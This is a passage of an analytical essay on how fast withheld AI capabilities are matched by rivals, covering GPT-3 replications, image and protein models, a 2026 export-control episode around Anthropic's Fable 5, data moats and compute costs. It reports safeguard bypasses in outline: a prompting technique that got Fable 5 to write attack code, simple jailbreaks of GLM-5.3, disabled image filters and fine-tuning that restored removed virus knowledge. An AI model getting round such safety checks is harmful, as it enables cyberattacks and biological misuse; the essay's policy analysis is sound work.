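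In April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3, Huawei announced PanGu-alpha, which had 200 billion weights and ran on the company's own Ascend chips. It matched GPT-3 in size, but nobody showed that it was as capable. Huawei had trained the largest version on about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), against 300 billion for GPT-3, so it used less than a fifth of the compute. The tests were mostly in Chinese, and Huawei published only much smaller versions.

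The first real match for GPT-3 was Gopher, a model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, trained in November and December 2020, about seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Gopher had 280 billion weights and beat GPT-3 on most of the tests the two had in common. DeepMind did not release the weights and said nothing publicly about the model until December 2021, so going by public announcements would make OpenAI's exclusivity look a year longer than it was.

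People outside the large laboratories waited much longer for weights. Meta announced OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta deliberately copied GPT-3, and OPT-175B's average score on 14 language tasks was about the same as GPT-3's without examples in the prompt and slightly lower with them. Meta trained the model on 992 Nvidia A100 chips over about two months and published a logbook recording how often the hardware failed. In July 2022, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released BLOOM. They trained it on a French public supercomputer under a grant worth about €3 million. Anybody could download BLOOM, though its licence forbade some uses.

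Ben Cottier studied this episode in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), written for the research group Rethink Priorities. Cottier looked at models similar to GPT-3 or better and worked out who trained each one, when, with how much compute and how large a team, and how the developers arrived at the capability. The evidence came from published papers and people who knew the field. Cottier distinguished replication, where a group sets out to copy a model, from incremental research, where it builds something of its own on the same published ideas. OPT-175B is the clear case of replication, while Gopher counts as incremental research.

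Cottier found that compute was the main obstacle to reproducing GPT-3, followed by finding people with the skill to run such a large training job. Secrecy about the method mattered less, since OpenAI had described the model in some detail. Cottier also described a "diffusion cascade", in which others publish datasets, software and smaller models that each make the next attempt cheaper, even if the finished model stays closed. For example, EleutherAI, a volunteer group that started in 2020 to reproduce GPT-3, produced a public dataset that Meta later used in part for OPT.

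DeepMind's seven months and Meta's 23 fit this explanation. DeepMind had the compute immediately but didn't want to publish. The groups that did want to publish needed a grant, a sponsor or a change of mind at a rich company. The long wait for open weights therefore reflects the time it took for one group to have both the money and the willingness to publish, more than the difficulty of building GPT-3.

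OPT and BLOOM also came out after OpenAI had released a better model than the original GPT-3. When Stanford University's HELM project compared language models in November 2022, OPT-175B scored a little above the original GPT-3 and BLOOM a little below it. Both scored far below text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions.

### Images and proteins

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced on 6 April 2022, turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI gave access to a small group of users at first, and said it wanted to learn about risks such as pornography, violent images and false pictures of real people. Google announced Imagen on 23 May, less than seven weeks later. In Google's own tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. Google gave similar reasons for withholding Imagen.

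The release of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, four and a half months after DALL-E 2 appeared, ended the restraint. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway had developed the method, and the company Stability AI paid for the training. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, put the cost of the computing at about $600,000. Anyone could download the model and run it on a good home graphics card, and users soon learned to switch off its filter for explicit images. A later Stanford comparison found that DALL-E 2 followed descriptions more faithfully, but Stable Diffusion's pictures were close enough in quality for most purposes, including most of the harmful ones OpenAI had worried about.

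The Munich researchers had published the method behind Stable Diffusion in December 2021, before DALL-E 2 existed, so Stable Diffusion was hardly a response to it. Two groups were already developing similar image generators, and only one of them intended to withhold its model.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a useful comparison because the reasons for secrecy had little to do with misuse. It predicts the shape into which a protein, a chain of amino acids, folds. That shape largely determines what the protein does. On 30 November 2020 AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its accuracy was close to that of experiments. DeepMind intended to publish the method in a journal, but for months other scientists had little information about it beyond a conference talk.

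David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington worked from that talk and in June 2021 posted RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites the case as evidence of a "four minute mile" effect, where others put effort into something once one group has shown it can be done. Both teams' papers appeared on 15 July, and DeepMind released its code and weights that day. It's unclear whether RoseTTAFold led DeepMind to release them sooner. If it did, its value went beyond its own accuracy, because it also gave researchers earlier access to the more accurate model.

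DeepMind was more guarded with AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. This version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, and DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs. Scientists could use the model through a web page that limited daily use and allowed only a short list of molecules. *Nature* published the paper without the code, and more than a thousand researchers signed a letter of protest. Within days DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months. It did so on 11 November and made the weights available to academics on request.

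Chai Discovery, a start-up that had raised about $30 million, had already released a comparable model, Chai-1, on 9 September. On a standard test of fitting small molecules into proteins, it succeeded 77% of the time, against 76% for AlphaFold 3. AlphaFold 3 had therefore been exclusive in predicting drug binding, the commercially important use, for about four months. In November a group at MIT published Boltz-1 under a licence that allowed commercial use, which DeepMind's did not.

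| Withheld model | Matched by | Interval | What "matched" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | 6 months | Same size and similar perplexity on most test sets; anyone could download it |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months | Better on most shared tests; only DeepMind could use it |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta) | 23 months | About the same average on 14 tasks; researchers could apply for the weights |
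| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM | 25 months | Same size, slightly lower scores; anyone could download it |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Imagen (Google) | 1.5 months | People preferred its pictures in Google's tests; only Google could use it |
| DALL-E 2, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 4.5 months | Similar picture quality, less faithful to the description; anyone could download it |
| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold | 6.5 months | Close to its accuracy but below it; anyone could use it |
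| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Chai-1 | 4 months | Equal on one test of drug binding |

Apart from the open copies of GPT-3, every interval is seven months or less, and some are too short for copying to explain. Epoch AI notes that a rival who learns a method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and usually has to work out first why the method succeeds. Imagen followed after only seven weeks, so Google must already have been well advanced. Withholding a model lets a developer control what others can copy, but it doesn't stop work they have already begun.

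The table probably understates how well withholding works, since people remember the models that somebody copied. A withheld model that nobody matched for years, or that nobody heard of, would not appear in it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic made a similar decision about a much more capable model. The company, whose chief executive Dario Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 paper, announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software and build complete working attacks on them without human help. It gave about 50 organisations access under the name Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them, and notes that Anthropic had never before published a model's documentation (244 pages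 in this case) without selling the model.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Willison quotes the company's announcement: "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". Anthropic aimed to eventually offer models of that class to everybody, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It was therefore claiming a head start for defenders that would last until those safeguards were ready, and it gave no date for that.

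On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected "many other AI companies" to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. Later that month, according to Udinmwen's *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (2026), the chief executive of Z.ai told Elon Musk that the company's GLM models would reach Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027.

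OpenAI did not need six months to reach similar hacking ability. Its GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the two. AISI, a British institute, estimates how long a human expert would take over each of its hacking tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In February it had calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Both April models were well above that trend. Six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted a limit on the amount of text the model could process.

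Mythos Preview was still better at long attacks. On the 32-step simulated company network, a newer version of it succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. On a second network, which no model had beaten before, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. But GPT-5.5 was close, and OpenAI can't have copied Mythos Preview in a few weeks, so the two companies must have been working in parallel, much as Google and OpenAI had been with pictures.

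Unlike the GPT-2 delay, the head start had a result that could be counted. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws the model finds. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, but it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and software maintainers would probably need such tools.

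In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the company had gone from permitting a handful of users to releasing a public version in under three months.

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which only the trusted partners received. The main difference is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the model from answering when a request looks like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that gets slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Everyone can use the underlying model through the service,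 so the developer is withholding only some of its behaviour, and that exclusivity depends on the classifiers.

### Eighteen days under export control

Three days after the release, the US government decided that the filter was not enough. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to demonstrate the attack, and their report had reached the government. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off worldwide.

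Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique did not unlock any special capability. When it gave eight other models the same demonstration, all eight could write the attack code, including Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

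If that test is right, the order denied foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company the same day. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but the government has published no competing one. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that officials had acted on their own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Officials may also have worried about other bypasses, since one had appeared three days after launch and the same filter restricted access to the full abilities of Mythos 5.

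The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts ordinary programming work more often than before.

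The Commerce Department had imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The letter rested on two provisions, one allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and the other allowing a licence requirement where exports might end up with foreign military intelligence. The second provision names specific countries, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out, so it is an odd basis for an order that applied equally to Canadians.

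The harder legal question is whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. The law treats releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But the user of Fable 5 never receives the weights, the design or the source code. The bureau said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it doesn't already have that power.

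The government's best argument is that distillation lets part of the technology leak through ordinary access, and Anthropic has itself complained of distillation by Chinese companies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules expressly say that giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has instead suggested treating individual answers as controlled technology when they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. That might work for an answer about a weapon,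 but the June letter named whole models, not particular answers.

The sceptics have the better case on the text of the rules, and the procedure also drew complaints. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the department controls an emerging technology. Kessler later told the committee that the kind of letter the department had sent needed no interagency review.

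No court has settled these questions. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned. The government can therefore still threaten to use this power. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Asked what would make the next company volunteer, Kessler said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on the day of the second letter that it was releasing its newest models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request.

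With one letter to one company, the directive removed a capability from the whole world within hours, which no chip control could do. But it affected only the models Anthropic itself was running.

### Has anyone published a Mythos?

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (29 September 2026), Fasano, Fleischer and three colleagues at Anthropic recalled the company's forecast that others would build models like Mythos Preview and wrote that "those models have now arrived". They meant Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against the protected Claude models.

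GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview can both build complete attacks, though not necessarily equally well. GLM-5.3 was out by the middle of September. If it trails closed models by the lag that Barry measured for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, it matches the best closed models of March at the latest, just before Mythos Preview appeared. Most likely, anyone can now download the kind of ability Anthropic withheld in April, at a somewhat lower level. Epoch AI got working Firefox exploits from GLM-5.3 in October, which suggests that the difference may not matter much to an attacker.

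Anthropic's forecast was, if anything, too cautious. Its window of 6 to 12 months, counted from 2 June, opened only this week, but by the company's own account the first unprotected rival arrived in September. It is harder to judge whether "many" companies have reached that level. If Fasano and colleagues are right, Z.ai's chief executive kept his promise three months early; if Barry is right, he has not yet kept it and has a few weeks left.

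Measured from the April announcement, the defenders' head start over freely downloadable models was a little over five months, well within the range of the earlier cases. Closed models also improved in that time. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, the two new OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

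## Data as the scarce input

In the late 2010s, many investors and executives thought the companies with the most users would own the best data, so rivals would struggle to train models as good as theirs.

### The data moat

In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (2016), Andrew Ng argued that leading teams could copy one another's software within one or two years but could hardly ever get one another's data. Ng, who then led AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, called data "the defensible barrier for many businesses". This was plausible at the time because most commercial systems learned from examples that people had labelled, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of transcribed audio.

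Wladawsky-Berger (2017), a former IBM executive, described a loop that would widen the advantage, in which more users produce more data, which improves the service and attracts more users. That same month, The Economist's *The world's most valuable resource is no longer oil, but data* (2017) called Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft titans that "look unstoppable". Neither article gave a date, so the claims can be tested only by whether the loop did shut others out.

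Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's Chinese business, applied the argument to countries in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. According to Fortune (2018), Lee held that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers are enough and access to data matters most. In September 2018, Lee told a forum that China would be the Saudi Arabia of data and would match the United States in AI technology in five years (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). At New York University, Lee suggested that China could pull ahead in business AI in as few as two years (NYU Tandon, *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*).

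Lee meant the data from mobile payments, meal deliveries and shared bicycles. China produced dozens of times as much of it as America. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Lee conceded that Google probably had more users than Tencent, the owner of the WeChat app. But Tencent knew more about each user, because people in China did nearly everything through WeChat.

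The main early dissent came from investors. In *The Empty Promise of Data Moats*, Casado and Lauten (2019) admitted that their firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had often promoted the loop, but they now doubted that it existed for companies selling software to businesses. A telephone network becomes more useful to each caller as others join, whereas a company that collects customer data usually has only an advantage of scale. That advantage shrinks as the collection grows, because new records cost more to find and clean, and overlap more with the old ones. They cited a customer-support chatbot for which collecting more questions stopped helping once the collection covered about 40% of what customers asked. They made an exception for companies with data sources that few others can reach, such as the credit bureau Equifax.

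Other critics disputed the claim about China. Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that people exaggerated China's strength in AI. The economist Preston McAfee argued in *Review of AI Superpowers* that if the Chinese market is so peculiar that only Chinese companies can succeed there, as Lee claimed, its data will be nearly useless elsewhere. MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019) gave China the advantage in detail about each user and in access to public cameras, and the United States the advantage in accuracy and diversity. It also noted that some systems generate their own data, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The forecast that has aged best of all these is that if such methods spread, data would become less valuable, and advanced chips and researchers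 more valuable.

### Rebuilding the private datasets

The best-known models of 2019 to 2021 were trained on text and images that their developers collected from the open web, so others could collect the same data. For GPT-2, OpenAI used pages that Reddit users had linked to approvingly. Gokaslan and Cohen rebuilt this dataset as OpenWebText for their replica of GPT-2, and their version was about the same size.

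EleutherAI released the Pile, a public dataset of more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the dataset as an attempt to mimic GPT-3's data. EleutherAI never trained a model of GPT-3's size, mainly because it lacked the chips rather than the data. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had about a ninth as many weights.

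CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, allows a closer test, because outsiders trained models of the same design on their own data. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain that each training step presents 32,768 images with their captions. The networks learn to give matching pairs similar lists and mismatched pairs different ones. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a description of each possible answer and picks the closest. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object, it equalled a standard older network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that network had trained on. This already weakened Ng's argument, because captions that people had written for other reasons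 could replace expensive labels.

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, when the largest open collections had around ten million. It searched public web pages for captions containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each one. It published some of the trained models but not the pairs.

LAION, a volunteer group, published 413 million image-text pairs on 20 August 2021, seven and a half months after CLIP appeared. *LAION-400-Million Open Dataset* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how the volunteers searched Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, for images with a text description attached. They dropped very short descriptions, tiny images and duplicates, then used OpenAI's published CLIP model to score the remaining pairs and discarded the poor matches. At its fastest, with 100 download processes and a single consumer graphics card, the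 system added 25 million pairs a day. At that rate the whole set would have taken 17 days, but the actual collection took a few months.

In March 2022 LAION released a set of 5.85 billion pairs. The volunteers had started with about 50 billion, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), so the filter and other checks removed nearly nine in ten. On 15 September 2022, twenty months after CLIP's announcement, Beaumont (2022), in *Large Scale OpenCLIP*, declared the replication complete. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, analysed the results. L/14 and H/14 are two sizes of model, of which H/14 is the larger:

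| Model | Pairs in the dataset | Pairs processed in training, with repeats | Correct on ImageNet | Right image in the top five for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI L/14 | 400 million, private | About 13 billion | 75.5% | 61.1% |
| Open L/14 | 413 million | About 12 billion | 72% | 68.1% |
| Open L/14 | 2.3 billion | 32 billion | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| Open H/14 | 2.3 billion | 32 billion | 78.0% | 73.4% |

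With a dataset of the same size and about the same amount of training, the open model scored more than three points lower than OpenAI's on ImageNet. To close the gap, the volunteers needed almost six times as many image-caption pairs and about two and a half times as much training. OpenAI's data selection therefore helped on ImageNet, but it gave worse results for finding the image that matches a caption, where even the model trained on the smaller open dataset scored seven points higher.

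Cherti and colleagues also measured how fast each kind of model improves. The error E falls with training compute C as

E = β × C^α.

"Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning" compares OpenAI's CLIP models with open models trained on the public LAION dataset. On ImageNet, the scaling exponent (α) was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for the open ones, so ten times the compute removes about 31% of the error with OpenAI's data and 22% with LAION's. For finding images, the open models improve faster, with the same increase in compute removing 17% of the error, compared with 11% for OpenAI's. According to the paper, the training data probably explains these differences, because the model designs were identical and changing the batch size had little effect.

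LAION's reconstruction still relied partly on OpenAI, because it used OpenAI's own CLIP model to choose the pairs. If OpenAI had kept CLIP's weights private as well, the volunteers would have needed another filter. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), by Xu, Xie and colleagues at Meta, showed that pairs could be selected without CLIP. The team worked from OpenAI's published description, using a similar list of search terms and the same cap of 20,000 pairs per term. With 400 million pairs and OpenAI's training settings, a mid-sized model reached 70.8% on ImageNet, against 68.3% for OpenAI's version, so the description had been enough to reproduce most of the dataset's value.

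By the time the volunteers matched the old model, Google had reached 85.7% with BASIC, a much larger model trained on up to 6.6 billion private pairs and a private set of labelled images. Wortsman (2023) reports in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* that the best open CLIP model reached 80.1% in January 2023. It's hard to tell how much of Google's advantage came from the data, because its models also differed in size and design.

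LAION built its collection quickly, without curating it, and warned users of this. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University found links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the larger of its datasets. LAION withdrew the dataset until it could publish a cleaned version.

### Why China's consumer data did not decide the race

Lee's five-year forecast ended in September 2023, the year before DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model to equal GPT-4. Lee's date was therefore too early for general AI, although China did become the only close competitor. The forecast is harder to judge for payments, deliveries and face recognition, which are closer to what Lee had in mind, because Lee did not specify how parity should be measured.

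The reason Lee gave has held up less well than the date. A language model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and programming languages from billions of pages because all of these help it predict the next word. A record that a customer paid 18 yuan for noodles at 12:40 helps predict the customer's next lunch, but it contains almost nothing about how to summarise a contract or repair a program. The first of the five premises therefore failed, because the capability didn't require the data that China had in abundance. The data it did require was largely on the open web, where English is by far the most common language and where Chinese companies could collect it as easily as American ones. 01.AI, the company Lee founded in 2023, trained its Yi models on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, mostly from the web.

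Lee was also wrong to think that the age of discovery had ended. GPT-3 and the models that learned to reason step by step came after his book.

The loop from users to data does work for products that predict things about users or current events. McAfee had singled out web search, because people keep looking for new things and the company that sees the most queries notices first. In August 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this helped keep its results better than theirs. In September 2025 he ordered Google to share some of its search index and data on users' behaviour with qualified competitors, which suggests that rivals could not rebuild the data from the open web.

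### The data that is scarce now

Much of the data that AI companies now pay for is made to order. For example, a lawyer, chemist or programmer writes a hard problem, along with an answer or a marking scheme. Suppliers of such work can become chokepoints, but Meta's purchase of 49% of the data supplier Scale AI for $14.3 billion in June 2025 did not deny the work to Google and OpenAI. Both cut back their business with Scale because they did not want a rival to learn what they were ordering, and they moved to other suppliers, such as Surge AI and Mercor.

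Practice environments are the other kind of scarce data. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. For office work, this requires a working imitation of the software, a supply of tasks and a program that checks the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments within a year. A rich competitor can commission its own, so the barrier is more cost than ownership.

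Records of how people use AI products come closest to the data moat of 2017. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its code suggestion model on whether programmers accept the suggestions. It reported in September 2025 that a model updated this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. A company without users can't train a model this way, but the improvement is in one narrow skill, and Cursor has not shown that competitors can't match it by other means.

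Sources of training data have also become less open. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that within a year website owners had told AI crawlers to stay out of more than a quarter of the most important sources in C4, a widely used web dataset. OpenAI, and later its imitators, used links posted on Reddit to find GPT-2's training text. Reddit now sells access to its data, and Google agreed in 2024 to pay about $60 million a year for it. Companies that collected pages before the restrictions still have them, so the restrictions hurt latecomers most. Open collection continues, though. LAION's *News & releases* lists a dataset with 13 million hours of video.

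a16z, as Andreessen Horowitz now calls itself, advises start-ups to build in "walled gardens" of restricted data, such as legal and medical archives. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because Casado and Lauten had made an exception for exactly such sources in 2019. Ng, too, has come to call data moats a "controversial topic", in *How to Build AI Startups Part 2*.

### Running out of text

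A shortage of public text would affect everyone, so it would make AI exclusive only if some companies had private text to use instead.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, first forecast that developers would exhaust the supply of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they revised the forecast, estimating the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expecting models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is efficient for their size. The later date reflected evidence that well-filtered web pages work about as well as books for training, and that a model can read the same text several times with little loss.

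Alibaba said in April 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about 12% of the estimated stock. If datasets double every year from then, they will reach 300 trillion tokens in spring 2028, near the middle of the revised range. But some of Qwen3's training data was synthetic text written by other models, so Alibaba used less than 36 trillion tokens of human text.

Synthetic data has made the date when human-written text runs out less important. Microsoft's phi-4, a small model from December 2024, was trained on a mixture that was about 40% synthetic. It beat GPT-4o, which had generated much of the synthetic text, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. DeepSeek went further in January 2025. To train R1-Zero, it gave an existing language model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct ones, without showing it any worked solutions.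 The model's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Synthetic data has limits. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of a model learns only from the previous one's output, rare facts disappear and the text eventually turns to nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that this does not happen if developers keep the original human text and add synthetic text to it, which is closer to what companies do. Checkable answers are also much easier to find in mathematics and programming than in subjects such as history. Where the method works, a company can make up for missing data by spending more on computing, much as MacroPolo predicted in 2019.

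### Keeping dangerous biology out of open models

The newest claim about data is that leaving dangerous biological data out of training, or restricting access to it, would keep hazardous abilities out of models that anyone can download. The goal is to deny people those abilities, which filters on a developer's online service can't do once the weights are public.

The Arc Institute, a research centre in California, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data for Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA that it released in February 2025. As a result, the model was poor at predicting those genomes. In November, Black, Hanke and colleagues reported in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that they had trained Evo 2 further on 110 viruses that infect humans. The altered model became better at predicting unseen human viruses.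 It could also identify mutations that help the virus behind COVID-19 escape immunity, but only slightly better than chance. The exclusion was therefore partly reversible, though the recovered ability was weak.

Filtering has lasted longer in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on text with material relevant to biological weapons removed. The filtered models did badly on questions about that subject but matched the unfiltered models on other subjects. When the team tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on relevant text, more than ten times as much as models given protective training only after their initial training. But they could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool might supply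 what the filter had removed. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and a stronger one may be able to work out the missing facts from the biology it did learn.

Both experiments relied on data that an attacker could also find. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a February 2026 paper in *Science* by a group of biosecurity researchers, therefore proposes controls on the data. Its "Biosecurity Data Levels" would leave most biological data open and restrict the most worrying new results, such as measurements that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. This version of the claim is stronger than the one about web text, because such measurements require a laboratory and few groups produce them. It is too early to say whether the controls will work.

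The argument that scarce data will keep AI capabilities exclusive assumes that models will keep needing as much of it. This is its weakest premise, since the amount needed may fall. In March 2025 the US National Academies judged that the available data were not sufficient to train a model to design a new virus. Six months later King, Hie and colleagues used Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the genomes produced working phages in the laboratory. They started from a well-studied family of phages that is harmless to people, so this is weak evidence about human viruses. They trained the models on genomes that were already public.

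## Computing power and the falling cost of a fixed capability

If more computing can make up for missing data, the cost of computing may keep others out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known version of this claim in India in June 2023. The venture capitalist Rajan Anandan asked him whether three very clever Indian engineers with $10 million, rather than $100 million, could build something substantial in AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025), Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models. He added that they shouldn't try, that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both. Anandan answered that Indian entrepreneurs did intend to try, according to DailyAI.

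Altman's remark circulated again in January 2025, when DeepSeek had a model close to OpenAI's with a reported training cost of $5.6 million. Back in India that February, Altman said that people had taken the remark out of context. In Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks*, he says he meant staying at the frontier of pre-trained models, which he still thought was expensive. He said that small models that reason step by step were not cheap either, but were "doable". A year later, he told a summit that India was well positioned to lead in AI. *'India well positioned to lead and shape AI', says Sam Altman* (Padmanabhan, 2026) called this a sharp turn, although Altman did not say there what $10 million could buy.

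The 2023 remark had no time limit and can be read in two ways. If it meant that $10 million is not enough to keep up with OpenAI, it has held. DeepSeek's $5.6 million is not a counterexample, because it covers only the final training run of one model, at an assumed rental price, and excludes staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. The remark was much weaker as a claim that $10 million would never buy a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in June 2023, because the price of that level of capability was already falling.

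### How the price of a fixed level falls

Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability every h months. After t months there have been t/h halvings, so a requirement that started at C has fallen to

C × 2^(−t/h).

The cost in money falls faster, because chips also improve. If the price of one operation halves every k months, the cost halves every H months, where

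1/H = 1/h + 1/k.

A reasonable value for h is eight months, as the estimates below show. For k, Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. With h = 8 and k = 24, H is six months. A model that costs $100 million to train today then becomes cheaper as follows:

| Months later | Operations needed | Price per operation | Cost of the same level |
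|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | $100 million |
| 12 | 35% | 71% | $25 million |
| 24 | 12.5% | 50% | $6.3 million |
| 36 | 4.4% | 35% | $1.6 million |
| 48 | 1.6% | 25% | $390,000 |

The price reaches $10 million after 20 months. Better methods alone would take 27 months to cut it that far, and better chips alone would take 80.

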